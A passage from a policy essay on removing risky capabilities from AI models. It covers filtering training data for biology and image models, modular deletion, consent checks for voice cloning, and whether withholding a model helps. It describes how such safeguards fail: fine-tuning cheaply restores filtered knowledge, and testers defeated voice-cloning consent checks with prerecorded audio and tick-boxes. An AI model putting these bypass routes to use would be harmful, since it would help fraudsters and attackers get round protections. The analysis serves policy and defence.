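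Maiwald and colleagues then restored the lost performance in the largest model for under $80. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. They trained each model only once, and their tests measure skill at prediction, not the ability to cause harm. Still, their result is a problem for anyone relying on the data being scarce, because most of the sequences are public.

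A narrower exclusion might have sacrificed less. In models with 650 million parameters, Maiwald and colleagues compared removing only proteins from human-infecting viruses with removing all viral proteins and their close relatives. The broad filter discarded 42 times as many sequences but had only 1.6 times the effect on the models' performance on viral proteins. This is a reason to test narrower exclusions before adopting a broad one, though the broad filter's advantage grew with model size and a DNA model may behave differently.

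### Whether a cheap repair makes the filter pointless

A determined group can restore the capability by fine-tuning the model for $80, but many people who might misuse a model will never fine-tune one. Suppose that filtering virology out of an open model's training data removes 10% of the model's benefit and stops everyone who only types prompts, and that these people account for 70% of the marginal harm, so 30% remains. By the earlier formulas, the filtered model is better than the complete one once H exceeds about 0.14 times B. Publishing nothing is better still once H exceeds 3 times B.

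If people who can fine-tune account for 95% of the harm instead, a and m add up to 1.05. Then the filtered model is never the best choice, and the developer should publish either the complete model or none. Pandemic weapons may be such a case, since anyone able to make one could probably fine-tune the model too.

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that data filtering slows or deters misusers of open biology models but doesn't block them, and that language models can help people remove such safeguards. As AI agents take over more of the technical work, the share of harm from people who can't do that work themselves will fall.

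### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the missing nudes

Stability AI used the same method for images in November 2022, when it released version 2.0 of its open image generator, Stable Diffusion. Users of early versions could delete the safety filter, so the company removed sexual images from the training data instead. Fortune (2022) reported that Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users the company had to choose between stopping people from generating images of children and stopping them from generating pornography.

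Many users were angry. The Decoder quotes a moderator of Unstable Diffusion, an online community, who objected that nobody restricts what an artist's brush can draw. Mostaque replied that users could fine-tune the model on sexual images themselves, and that no critic had explained why anyone should publish a model trained on both sexual content and pictures of children. His first point weakens his second, because if users could easily add sexual images back, they could also recreate the combination that Stability wanted to avoid.

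Users blamed data removal for changes it had not caused. The model no longer imitated artists such as Greg Rutkowski on request, and some users suspected that Stability had deleted those artists' work from the training data. Mostaque attributed this change, and the model's greater difficulty depicting celebrities, to how the new version processed text and images.

The filter did harm legitimate uses. On 7 December the company released version 2.1, made by fine-tuning 2.0 on data from a less aggressive filter. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says that the new filter still removed adult content but produced fewer false positives, and that the model had become better at anatomy and hands. The first filter had probably discarded many harmless pictures of people, which made ordinary portraits worse.

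The removal was also incomplete. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports that later researchers found the 2.x models could still produce sexually explicit images.

### When two harmless subjects combine

Mostaque's choice arises because an image model can combine things it learned separately. A model trained on pictures of horses and pictures of astronauts can draw an astronaut on a horse, even if no training picture showed one. For the same reason, removing every illegal image from the training data isn't enough to prevent a model from producing sexual images of children. If it has learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult sexual content, it may combine the two.

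Thorn, a child-safety group, and All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit, recommend keeping images of children out of any training set that includes adult sexual content, because a model trained on both can combine them to produce sexual images of children. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations. To remove this capability in training, a developer has to leave out one of the two lawful kinds of images. For a general image generator, adult sexual content is usually the better one to leave out, because people need pictures of children for storybooks, school materials and family photographs.

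Creţu and colleagues tested training a model without images of children, using a harmless stand-in for the abusive images. The best of more than 20 automated detection methods found 94% of the images that showed children. In a training set of billions of images, the 6% it missed could amount to millions. They concluded that current methods of filtering out images of children give limited protection to hosted models and none to open ones.

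The filtering also distorted harmless pictures. The models had more trouble drawing playgrounds and were less likely to show a young woman when the prompt asked for a woman or a mother. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier model whose developers had filtered out images of people altogether. The filter worked, in that the developers could not get the model to draw anyone, but few customers would want an image generator that can't draw people.

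A developer can also satisfy the child-safety principle by dropping sexual content, so this study doesn't refute it. But "sexually explicit" is harder to define than "under 18", and a filter with a vague definition will either miss explicit images or discard many ordinary ones.

### Knowledge that comes back by other routes

*Deep Ignorance* tested how well users can supply missing knowledge in a prompt by asking models 1,000 new questions, each accompanied by a paper's abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well. A further defence, applied after training, made models worse at using such abstracts, but no defence withstood the abstracts combined with fine-tuning.

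A model trained on filtered data can still retrieve dangerous information through web search, so it needs safeguards on what it retrieves. *Deep Ignorance* observes that such retrieval may add little harm, because someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves. That is true of looking up a fact, but less true when a novice finds a technical paper and needs someone to explain it, or when an AI agent searches for and combines many papers.

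A model may also learn some of an excluded subject from the rest of its training data. Rathi and Radford note that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. They warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples a filter misses. Wei and colleagues found that Evo 2's internal calculations already carried some information about human viruses, although its developers had excluded those viruses from the training data. However, Maiwald and colleagues found that their protein models learned little about an excluded family of viruses from the families that remained.

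So far, filtering has had more effect the larger the model, up to about 5 billion parameters. The leading models are far larger, and their developers publish little about what they filter. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it". OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model released in 2025.

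### The cost of changing one's mind

Filtering training data produces one model with one set of abilities. A developer has to train two models to give a biosecurity laboratory one that can discuss advanced virology and everyone else one that can't. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls this prohibitively expensive at the scale of the leading systems. Mistakes in the filter are also expensive to correct, because the developer has to train the model again.

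A developer can restore removed knowledge more easily than by retraining from scratch. Stability fixed its filter by fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford expect that a developer could train the missing material back into a copy of the model for trusted users fairly efficiently, and *Deep Ignorance* suggests giving such users a model that can consult a restricted database. A developer can count on restoring the knowledge more easily than attackers only if it has data they lack. With public virus sequences, any method that makes this easier for the developer also helps everyone else.

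A newer method avoids the second training run. Anthropic and AE Studio, a technology company, add a separate group of artificial neurons, or *module*, to the model for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, only the virology module learns from it, while the rest of the model stays fixed. The developer can later delete the module or leave it in. One training run with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an obscure programming language gave 16 possible versions of the model, one for each combination of modules kept.

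*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) found that deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Deletion was also about as hard to undo by fine-tuning. The paper found signs that the method works better than one rival method when only some of the sensitive text is labeled. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they did real tasks. Anthropic hasn't used the method in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

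Anthropic also acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. Even a perfect module would divide knowledge by subject, not purpose, so deleting the virology module would also remove knowledge that vaccine researchers need.

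## Checking consent instead of content: voice cloning services

Voice cloning companies also can't tell a customer's purpose from the request. An honest customer and a fraudster may both upload a recording of the same young man and ask for the same sentence. But the young man's consent usually makes the copy legitimate, and the company can ask him for it.

### How software copies a voice

*Voice cloning* means generating speech that sounds like a particular person, usually from a short recording. OpenAI developed a voice cloning model, Voice Engine, in late 2022. The model learned how people with different voices, accents and styles would say a given text by training on recordings paired with transcripts. To copy a new voice, it needs a 15-second recording and its transcript. The software converts the recording into numbers that describe how the person sounds, and the model uses these numbers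 to generate new speech. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the model starts with random noise and turns it step by step into speech that closely matches how that person would say the text.

Nobody has to retrain the model for each speaker, so a customer needs no technical skill. The sample is short enough to take from a social media video. The security company McAfee says about three seconds is enough, according to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026).

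Suppose a cloned voice says, "Grandma, I've crashed the car." The line could come from a radio play whose actor agreed to the cloning, or from a scam call to the actor's real grandmother. The audio could be identical in both cases, so no classifier could tell them apart from the audio alone.

### From preset voices to custom ones

OpenAI first released Voice Engine without letting users copy voices. In September 2023 it added voices made with professional actors to ChatGPT, and in November it offered software developers six preset voices. Customers could have any text read aloud, but only in the voices OpenAI provided.

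OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (March 2024) described a small trial of voice cloning and announced that the company would not release the feature widely for the time being. Its partners in the trial had to get explicit consent from each speaker and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. They could not let individual users create their own voices, which excluded people who wanted to clone themselves, even though their consent was not in doubt. OpenAI argued that any broad release should include a check that the original speaker is knowingly taking part, and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. The list would presumably also block some ordinary people who sound like them.

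Three months later OpenAI limited GPT-4o, which can produce speech directly, to preset voices. In December 2025 it gave more businesses access to custom voices but kept them "limited to eligible customers" (Salama, 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice*). OpenAI's current developer guide describes two ways for customers to make a voice, with very different rules.

| | Voice from a written description | Voice from a recording |
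|---|---|---|
| Who can make one | Every customer of OpenAI's programming interface | Eligible customers, who must contact the sales team |
| What the customer supplies | A description of an adult voice | A sample of up to 60 seconds and a spoken consent phrase |
| Check on the speaker | None, since there is no speaker | Both recordings must come from the same person |
| Limit for each organisation | 100 voices | 20 voices |

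In the consent phrase, the speaker claims to own the voice and agrees that OpenAI may make a synthetic model of it. OpenAI publishes the phrase in 16 languages and rejects any recording that doesn't match the script.

### Inventing a voice and copying one

OpenAI has separated designing a voice from a description and copying a real person's voice into two capabilities with different risks. A shop that wants a calm voice for its help line can describe one without copying anybody, so restricting only copying takes little away from such customers. OpenAI has removed copying for most customers and filters it by consent for eligible ones.

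The division isn't perfect. OpenAI tells customers not to ask for an imitation of a named person, but someone could describe a woman's age, accent and rasp without naming her. The result would probably be too poor a likeness to fool her family easily.

A bigger problem is that many frauds don't need a familiar voice. Senator Maggie Hassan's April 2026 letters to four voice companies (Joint Economic Committee, 2026) give examples of scammers who use AI voices to pose as employees of banks, utilities and government agencies, or as romantic partners on dating apps. A victim who has never heard the bank employee will accept any convincing voice. Checking consent can't prevent this because the scammer hasn't copied anyone's voice. The company has to look at what the voice is being used to say and who is paying for it.

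### Who needs a copy of a real voice

Voice cloning most clearly benefits people who have lost their speech. During OpenAI's trial, doctors at a hospital group in Rhode Island restored the voice of a young patient who could no longer speak fluently because of a brain tumour. They used audio from a video she had recorded for a school project. A preset voice would have let her communicate, but it wouldn't have sounded like her.

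Translation is another use that depends on copying a voice. HeyGen, a video company, used Voice Engine to translate customers' speech into other languages while keeping their voices and accents, so a French speaker's English had a French accent. *Statement of Justin Brookman* (2025), Senate testimony for the nonprofit Consumer Reports, also lists audio editing, film dubbing and automated narration. With a voice clone, a narrator can correct a misread sentence without returning to the studio.

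Companies also advertise benefits that don't require copying a particular person's voice. Another of OpenAI's partners, Dimagi, used Voice Engine to give community health workers spoken feedback in Swahili and Sheng, which a preset voice could also do if it handled those languages well. ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) describes voice AI that reads official information to voters with visual impairments. Any clear voice would work for this. A developer estimating the benefit of cloning (B) should leave out uses like these, because they would still be possible without it.

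The remaining benefit is hard to measure because OpenAI chose the partners and the examples, and it gave no figures for how many people benefited or how much they would have paid. The patient's case is good evidence that cloning can matter a great deal to one person, but it doesn't show how many people are in her position.

### What the fraud figures count

In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. AARP, which campaigns for older Americans, puts the losses of people over 60 at $352 million. But the total includes scams that used fake profiles, chatbots and videos as well as voices. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) attributes $632 million of the losses to investment scams and just over $5 million, or less than 1%, to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble.

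By comparison, people reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors of all kinds in 2025, according to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency. That included nearly $1 billion to people posing as businesses and about $920 million to people posing as government officials. The agency doesn't say how much of this involved AI, so advocates who cite the $3.5 billion in arguments about voice cloning are describing a much larger problem.

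The $5 million figure is probably too low, because many victims never report a fraud and some never learn that software produced the voice. A study by Barrington, Cooper and Farid, quoted in Hassan's letters, found people "poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones". But victims can also blame AI for calls that didn't use it. NBC Miami points out that scams on grandparents are older than the technology and that little research exists on how often they use AI. A frightened grandfather may mistake an ordinary impostor for his grandson and later assume that the caller used a clone. One Consumer Reports member with more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence fell for a call from a supposed nephew. Such stories show that the calls are convincing, but they don't establish whether the callers used AI.

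The FBI notes that investment scams of every kind cost victims more than $8 billion, and concludes that many victims don't realise how much AI may be involved. But the gap between $8 billion and $632 million could equally mean that most investment scams don't use AI.

A few large thefts may account for much of the harm from cloning. Hassan's letters describe a bank manager in Hong Kong who approved $35 million in transfers in 2020 after someone used a cloned voice to impersonate a client. That is about seven times the losses reported for all distress scams in 2025. Some of the harm isn't financial. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a call that used a clone of President Biden's voice, made with ElevenLabs' software, to tell them not to vote in the primary.

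Families and banks can reduce this harm without help from voice cloning companies. In *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, Arshad (2026) reports a marketing professor's advice that every family agree on a safe word. OpenAI has urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. Both measures work wherever the clone came from, but a parent who hears a child screaming may forget to ask for the safe word.

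### Six companies and a tick-box

In March 2025 Consumer Reports published a study of six voice cloning companies: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. The researchers picked companies with free or cheap products and a range of approaches to misuse. They tried to clone an employee's voice on each service from audio that anyone could find online.

They succeeded easily with ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. None of the four had a technical way to confirm that the speaker had agreed. Customers only had to tick a box or make a similar statement that they had the right to clone the voice.

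Brookman says that the other two services, Descript and Resemble AI, made customers speak a specific phrase before they could create a clone. NBC Miami instead says that Resemble AI required customers to record the audio live, and that the researchers got past this check with a recording. NBC therefore counts five services with weak safeguards, while Brookman counts four. Descript's spoken consent statement was the strongest safeguard, and its main weakness was that someone could fake the statement with a clone made on another service.

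Descript was weaker at identifying its customers. Like Speechify, Lovo and PlayHT, it asked only for a name, an email address or both. Creating a clone was free on those four services, while Resemble AI charged $1 and ElevenLabs $5. Consumer Reports recommends collecting card details because even a small card payment could help the police trace a fraudster.

The small number of tests matters little for the four services that relied on a statement, because one successful attempt is enough to show that a service doesn't check consent. It matters more for Descript, because one failed attempt is weak evidence that a persistent attacker would also fail. The researchers chose the companies to represent different practices, so "four out of six" isn't an estimate for the whole industry. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* called for a technical check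 on consent at every company.

### What changed after the study

Speechify has since added a script for customers to read, but the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) alleges that the script protects nobody. Law students who tested the service for the group found that it accepted audio that didn't match the script. Customers could also skip the script by uploading a file and ticking a box. The students cloned a voice from a speech by Biden and had it repeat the New Hampshire message. The software also read out a plea from a supposed grandchild who needed $5,000 for bail. The group asked the FTC and state attorneys general to act under consumer protection law and state laws such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act. No court has ruled on the advocacy group's allegations, but other testers could easily repeat the experiments.

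ElevenLabs told Axios in April 2026 that it blocks the cloning of celebrities and public figures and uses automated and human reviews to find policy violations. That would help against another fake of Biden's voice. In that statement, ElevenLabs doesn't mention any check that an ordinary person has agreed to be cloned, and scammers use ordinary people's voices to deceive their relatives. Lovo and Speechify did not immediately respond to Axios. Consumer Reports' findings on Descript, Resemble AI, Lovo and PlayHT date from early 2025, and those companies may have changed their checks since.

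Hassan asked ElevenLabs how many times it had detected someone trying to clone a voice without consent, and how many of those attempts it had caught only after the customer made the clone. The second number would give a minimum for how many clones got past the company's checks. It wouldn't include cases nobody detected, so outsiders would still need to test the checks.

### When a consent check can replace removal

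A company can keep voice cloning and rely on a consent check only if it can verify that the speaker agreed. This is unusually practical for voices because the person who has to agree can prove who they are by speaking. Software compares the consent phrase with the voice sample to be cloned, much as face verification compares a face with a single template. Biology has no equivalent check, because a researcher's spoken promise to make vaccines is no evidence of what they will do.

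The check also has to be hard to fake. A tick-box barely inconveniences honest customers but stops only people who are unwilling to lie, so the share of benefit lost (a) is close to 0 and the share of harm missed (m) is close to 1, which is almost the same as having no filter. A spoken phrase could do much better. To use invented figures, if it lost 2% of the benefit and missed 10% of the harm, removal would be the better choice only when the harm was more than 9.8 times the benefit. OpenAI's guide gives no error rates for its check.

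The wording of the consent phrase affects how easily someone can fake consent. OpenAI uses a fixed phrase in each language, so a recording of a person saying it could be reused to make a clone they never agreed to. Consumer Reports suggests a unique script, which would make old recordings useless. Neither approach stops someone who already has a good clone of the victim, since they can use it to read any script. But they have little reason to trick another company into making a second clone unless it would be much better. The more serious gap is that scammers can use a service that doesn't check consent, or run an openly released voice model themselves.

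The consent check is a small burden for most honest users. Someone copying their own voice reads one sentence, and a hired actor reads one more line during a recording session. OpenAI's separate rule on eligible customers is a much larger burden, because a podcaster who wants to be heard in Spanish may not qualify. The company evidently doesn't trust the consent phrase enough to offer voice cloning to everyone. That caution may be justified, but without error rates for the check, outsiders can't tell whether the eligibility rule prevents much additional harm.

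Consent to cloning also doesn't cover everything the clone later says. OpenAI's consent phrase covers only creating the voice model. An actor who agreed to narrate a textbook might later hear the same voice in a political advertisement. Contracts can forbid this, and OpenAI's policies prohibit impersonation without consent, but these rules can be enforced only if someone notices the breach.

Screening the words can catch some of what a consent check misses. Consumer Reports recommends that companies automatically block phrases common in scams, and such a filter might have stopped the plea for bail money. It would also block some scriptwriters and people who train bank staff to recognise fraud, and a scammer could evade it by rewording the script. For invented voices, though, a company has no speaker to ask for consent, so it has to rely more on screening.

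### People who can no longer say the phrase

The patient whose voice the doctors restored from a school video would probably fail OpenAI's current consent check, because she had lost fluent speech and any departure from the script causes a failure. Even if she said every word correctly, her voice might no longer match the old recording. A check meant to protect speakers would then prevent her from using her own voice, even though she has more to gain from cloning than almost any other customer.

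People with a disease that slowly destroys speech can record the phrase and a good sample soon after diagnosis, if someone tells them to. That doesn't help people who lose their speech suddenly, for example through a stroke. The phrase may also be difficult for people who still have their voice, such as those who have a severe stammer or can't read. The 16 languages don't include Swahili, so a health worker in rural Kenya might have to consent in a language she doesn't speak well.

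A company could accept other evidence from these people. A hospital could confirm who the patient is and that she wants the copy, and a relative could supply an old video. Patients who can't speak can often still nod, type or sign a form. Staff would have to examine each case, which is slow, but few customers would need this review. Consumer Reports suggests that companies consider supervising cloning instead of leaving it to customers. An impostor would find it much harder to fool an employee who talks to the patient and her doctor than to tick a box.

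Consent is harder to establish when the person has died or can't communicate. A widow may want to hear her husband's voice reading to their children. His family may know that he would have been pleased, or they may disagree. The company can't check his consent with a spoken phrase, so it has to decide whose permission counts in his place.

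## Whether removal helps when others offer the same capability

If one voice cloning company turns a fraudster away, the fraudster can try another. Consumer Reports found four that asked only for a statement of consent. Opponents of removal generalize from cases like this. They argue that misusers will switch to other developers who already offer the capability, so removing it hurts honest users without preventing any misuse.

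The earlier calculation showed that the argument works only if misusers switch more easily than honest users. Misusers have one advantage, which is that they can ignore licences. For example, a company that wants a voice for its phone line can't lawfully use a model licensed only for non-commercial purposes, but a fraudster can use that model regardless of its licence.

The argument also assumes that each developer decides alone. Suppose five companies offer equally good cloning, and misusers always move to whichever services remain. Misuse would then stop only if all five withdrew, and one company withdrawing alone would prevent none of it. A company that considers only what the other four are doing will never withdraw, even if all five would prefer that nobody sold the product. When one company adds almost no harm by offering the product, that may be a reason to seek a rule that binds all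 of them, as the EU's ban on nudification does.

### Comparing a withheld tool with its rivals

In July 2025 Kyutai, a French research laboratory, published a speech model that can imitate the voice in a ten-second recording. It held back the *speaker encoder*, the component that turns the recording into numbers the model can use, and gave users hundreds of ready-made voices instead. Someone who wanted the model to speak in her own voice could donate a recording to the public collection, but then anyone else could use it too. Kyutai warns donors in its *Privacy Policy* that it has limited means of preventing misuse of the recordings.

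Kyutai withheld the encoder "to prevent abuse" and, according to the model's page, to ensure that people clone voices only with consent. It had also considered watermarking the audio. But *Streaming Sequence-to-Sequence Learning with Delayed Streams Modeling* (Zeghidour, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2025) points out that users of an open model can switch watermarking off. It also reports that Kyutai's own audio compression software removed most or all traces of the common watermarks.

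The same researchers asked listeners which of two clones sounded more like the original speaker, and turned the answers into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. On the usual scale, listeners choose a tool with a 100-point lead about 64% of the time.

| Tool | Access to cloning | Similarity, English | Similarity, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterbox | open download | 2,068 | not supported |
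| Dia | open download | 1,927 | 1,679 |
| Kyutai's model | withheld | 2,048 | 2,099 |
| ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 | paid service | 2,035 | 2,047 |
| ElevenLabs Flash | paid service | 1,932 | 1,894 |

In English, there was no clear difference in similarity between Chatterbox and Kyutai's model, and listeners rated Chatterbox's sound quality higher. An English-speaking fraudster could therefore already download most of what Kyutai was withholding. Kyutai ran this test itself, but it had no reason to exaggerate a rival's quality.

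In French, Dia was the only open rival in the test, and on the usual scale listeners would choose Kyutai's clone over Dia's about nine times in ten. A French fraudster could still have paid ElevenLabs for something nearly as good, so the restriction mainly affected people who wanted a tool that was free or left no record with a company. Even that benefit was shrinking, because a multilingual version of Chatterbox came out soon after the test.

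By September 2025, Kyutai itself had published a smaller English model, *tts-0.75b-en-public*, that accepts a user's own recording. In January 2026 it released Pocket TTS, which people can run on their own machines to clone a voice from any audio sample. According to Kyutai's *Pocket TTS* page, the model needs only two cores of an ordinary processor and produces speech about six times faster than real time on a laptop.

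*Text-to-speech*, the laboratory's overview of its speech models, presents cloning as a feature and doesn't explain why the laboratory stopped withholding it. The spread of open rivals would have been a sensible reason, but that is a guess. People who download the cloning version must share their contact details and accept terms that forbid cloning without consent. This is a weak barrier, especially since another distributor offers the same weights without the sign-up.

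Kyutai also publishes a version of Pocket TTS without cloning. In the spring of 2026, Kyutai's *Text-To-Speech* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed 35,800 downloads of that version and 32,600 of the one with cloning. Many users apparently needed only a computer voice and would have lost nothing if Kyutai had withheld cloning. The counts are rough evidence, though, because some people may have chosen the version without cloning to avoid the sign-up.

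### Which misusers would switch

Even where good substitutes exist, some misusers won't look for them. Undressing apps existed before the surge of sexualised images made with Grok. Many of the people behind that surge were probably acting on impulse, and such people may give up if they have to search for another tool, create an account or pay.

Removing voice cloning offers less protection of this kind because the substitutes are convenient. A teenager who wants to imitate a teacher may never install a speech model, but can upload a clip to a website. An organised fraud group can run its own model. Bartlett (2026), in *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers*, lists an open cloning model from Alibaba that supports ten languages, takes up 2.5 gigabytes and is licensed for commercial use.

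Switching can still reduce harm if the new tool keeps records. Someone who clones a voice on a company's website may leave a name, a card number and a copy of the recording, and the company can close the account, whereas running a model at home leaves no such records and no account to close. If withholding an open model pushes a harasser to a hosted service, the police have a better chance of finding the harasser.

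*Alania-2* (2026), a report on a Turkish speech model, describes a hosted service of this kind. Its developers don't release the weights, and they store each customer's statement of consent with the cloned voice. For the higher-quality "professional" clones, the speaker also has to read a text live so that the software can compare the voices. The report acknowledges that instant clones have no such check. Someone who moved to this service to misuse it could lie about consent, but the developers would have a record of the false statement.

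### Withdrawing a model after release

Microsoft tried to remove a speech model that people had already downloaded. It published the model, VibeVoice, on 25 August 2025. VibeVoice could generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between up to four speakers. On 4 September, Microsoft deleted the larger version and took down the code, according to *VibeVoice* (2025), a backup that an outsider had made about two days earlier.

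The next day Microsoft restored the project page without the code. It said people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", and that the project would stay disabled "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Microsoft could never meet that condition once other people had copies. In its current log, *VibeVoice* (2025), Microsoft says only that it removed the speech-generation code, not what the misuse was or how often it happened. The page still links to the weights of a smaller version.

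In 2026 people could still get the larger model from *vibevoice-models*, a collection of copies under Microsoft's original MIT licence, which lets anyone share the files. The collection's description lists an audible disclaimer, a watermark and a log of requests as protections that remain in the copies. The log helps only if whoever runs the model keeps it and lets someone else read it, which a fraudster won't do.

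Withdrawing a model after release can therefore hurt legitimate users more than criminals, because a university that installs only official software loses the tool while a fraudster can still use a copy. Withdrawal may still help, since fewer new users will find the model and Microsoft will no longer improve it. But these effects are much smaller than those of closing a hosted service, where the company has the only copy.

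If a developer never publishes a component, outsiders can't save copies of it, and the developer can still offer the capability later, as Kyutai did. But the developer has to withhold it based on a forecast of misuse, whereas Microsoft had seen actual misuse. To get that evidence without giving up control, a developer can first offer the model as a hosted service, watch what people do with it, and then decide whether to publish the weights.

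Microsoft was more careful with its next speech model in December 2025. It supplied fixed voices in a format that users couldn't easily replace, and asked anyone who wanted a custom voice to contact the team. Microsoft (2025) said it did this to reduce the risk of deepfakes and to make the speech start sooner. The faster start might have been reason enough, so the choice doesn't show how much Microsoft would sacrifice to prevent misuse.

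### Safety or sales

Motives are even harder to separate when a company withholds a capability from one group and sells it to another. In March 2026 the French company Mistral released Voxtral TTS, which can copy a voice from three seconds of audio. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI just released a text-to-speech model it says beats ElevenLabs* (2026) described the release as "the full model weights", but a guide from the software project vLLM, *mistralai/Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, explains that the public files omit the encoder needed to process a recording. People who download the model get 20 preset voices, while customers of Mistral's service can clone any voice they record.

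Mistral's launch announcement, *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026), gives no reason for the difference. A safety motive is plausible because Mistral can ban a customer who misuses its service but can't control a downloaded copy. However, the announcement doesn't mention any check on consent, and we might expect a company worried about impersonation to advertise one.

The commercial motive has more direct support. Mistral's download page, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, directs anyone who wants a custom voice to the company's paid platform. VentureBeat describes the strategy as attracting users with open weights, then charging for customisation and hosting. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, told the outlet that the company gives businesses the weights, helps customise them, and afterwards sees neither the weights nor the data. If that help includes cloning, Mistral has no more control over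 those copies of the model than over a public download.

Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* points out that this model's licence doesn't allow commercial use, though those of earlier Voxtral models did. Mistral attributes the restriction to the recordings behind the preset voices, which carry a non-commercial licence themselves. The company may have had no right to offer better terms, so the restriction isn't necessarily further evidence of a commercial motive.

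Mistral withheld much more from the public in October 2026. Mistral's *Voxtral 3* introduced a new speech model and a "Pro Voice" service that learns a speaker's style from 30 minutes of audio. The company advertises that customers can run the models on their own computers, but Le Recul's *Voxtral 3* (2026) reports that none of the new models can be downloaded, so doing this presumably requires a contract. The family includes speech-to-text models, which can't imitate anyone, so the danger of voice fraud doesn't explain why Mistral withheld them too. Mistral's *Voxtral TTS* page now marks the March model as deprecated and recommends the new one.

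None of this shows why Mistral left out the encoder in March. The motive doesn't change what people can download, but it does affect what other developers can learn from the decision. If Mistral was protecting sales, its choice isn't evidence that open cloning is dangerous. Outsiders can judge a developer's motive better when safety and revenue conflict. For example, OpenAI has kept custom voices from most of its paying customers, which is a stronger reason to believe that it fears misuse.

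### Buying time or keeping the ability scarce

Even an effective restriction may not last. Toner distinguishes between controlling the most advanced AI systems and controlling a fixed level of ability, such as enough to help a novice attack a power grid. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but once somebody has reached a given level of performance, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. By her account, something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

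She compares this with nuclear weapons. Governments can monitor uranium because a bomb needs a lot of it. If the amount needed kept falling, governments would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a given AI ability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective each year.

Toner still approves of companies keeping new abilities private for months or years, because the delay gives society time to prepare. Better forecasts also create time by letting people start earlier, and she commends trials that measure how much AI helps someone make a biological weapon. Her tentative suggestions for using the time include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and helping operators of power and water systems improve their security.

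Toner takes the opposing case, that dangerous abilities should stay scarce indefinitely, from a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. On their view, terrorists will try to use these abilities, society can't reliably stop the attacks, and a single successful one could kill thousands or even millions. The three recommend tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft, and building safeguards into the models. Toner accepts their description of the danger but thinks permanent scarcity would fail and would damage freedom.

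Much of the disagreement depends on whether defences can be ready before the capability spreads. Banks can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity within months, so a short delay in the spread of voice cloning could do lasting good. Defences against an engineered virus may take many years, and if they aren't ready when the capability spreads, the delay has only postponed the danger. Toner admits that this could happen, and says that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several threats arrive at once. But trying to keep a capability scarce permanently can also fail, and a society that relied on that scarcity might have prepared less.

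Advocates of scarcity could reply that the best models will always be able to defend against weaker ones. Toner expects this to help in some cases, but a hospital gains nothing from a powerful defensive model until someone uses it to fix the hospital's software.

The benefit of withholding a tool can depend greatly on how others use the delay. Suppose, as an invented example, that releasing a voice-cloning tool would add $10 million of fraud a month, but rivals will match the tool in six months. Withholding it prevents at most $60 million of fraud. If banks use those six months to adopt a defence that cuts all voice fraud from $50 million a month to $40 million, the defence will prevent another $60 million in its first six months and more after that. The developer can count that reduction as a benefit of withholding only if the banks would otherwise have adopted the defence later.

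### Measuring the marginal harm

A developer can start to judge whether its tool would add harm by comparing it with the tools people already have. Most published comparisons measure which voice clone listeners prefer. But a fraudster only needs a clone that a frightened parent believes over the phone, so a tool that loses every preference test might still be good enough for fraud. It would be more useful to play clones over a phone line to people who know the speaker and count how often they accept them as real. If the best available tool fools listeners 60% of the time and the new one 65%, releasing the new one adds little harm. If the available tool fools them only 10% of the time, its existence does little to justify releasing the new one.

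Preference tests give some reason to doubt that Mistral denied English-speaking misusers much by leaving out the encoder. *Voxtral TTS* (2026), Mistral's technical paper, reports that listeners preferred the model's clones to those of ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 in 68.4% of comparisons. In Kyutai's English test the year before, the open Chatterbox model led ElevenLabs Flash by 136 points, equivalent to about 69%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Mistral tested nine languages and asked about more than similarity.

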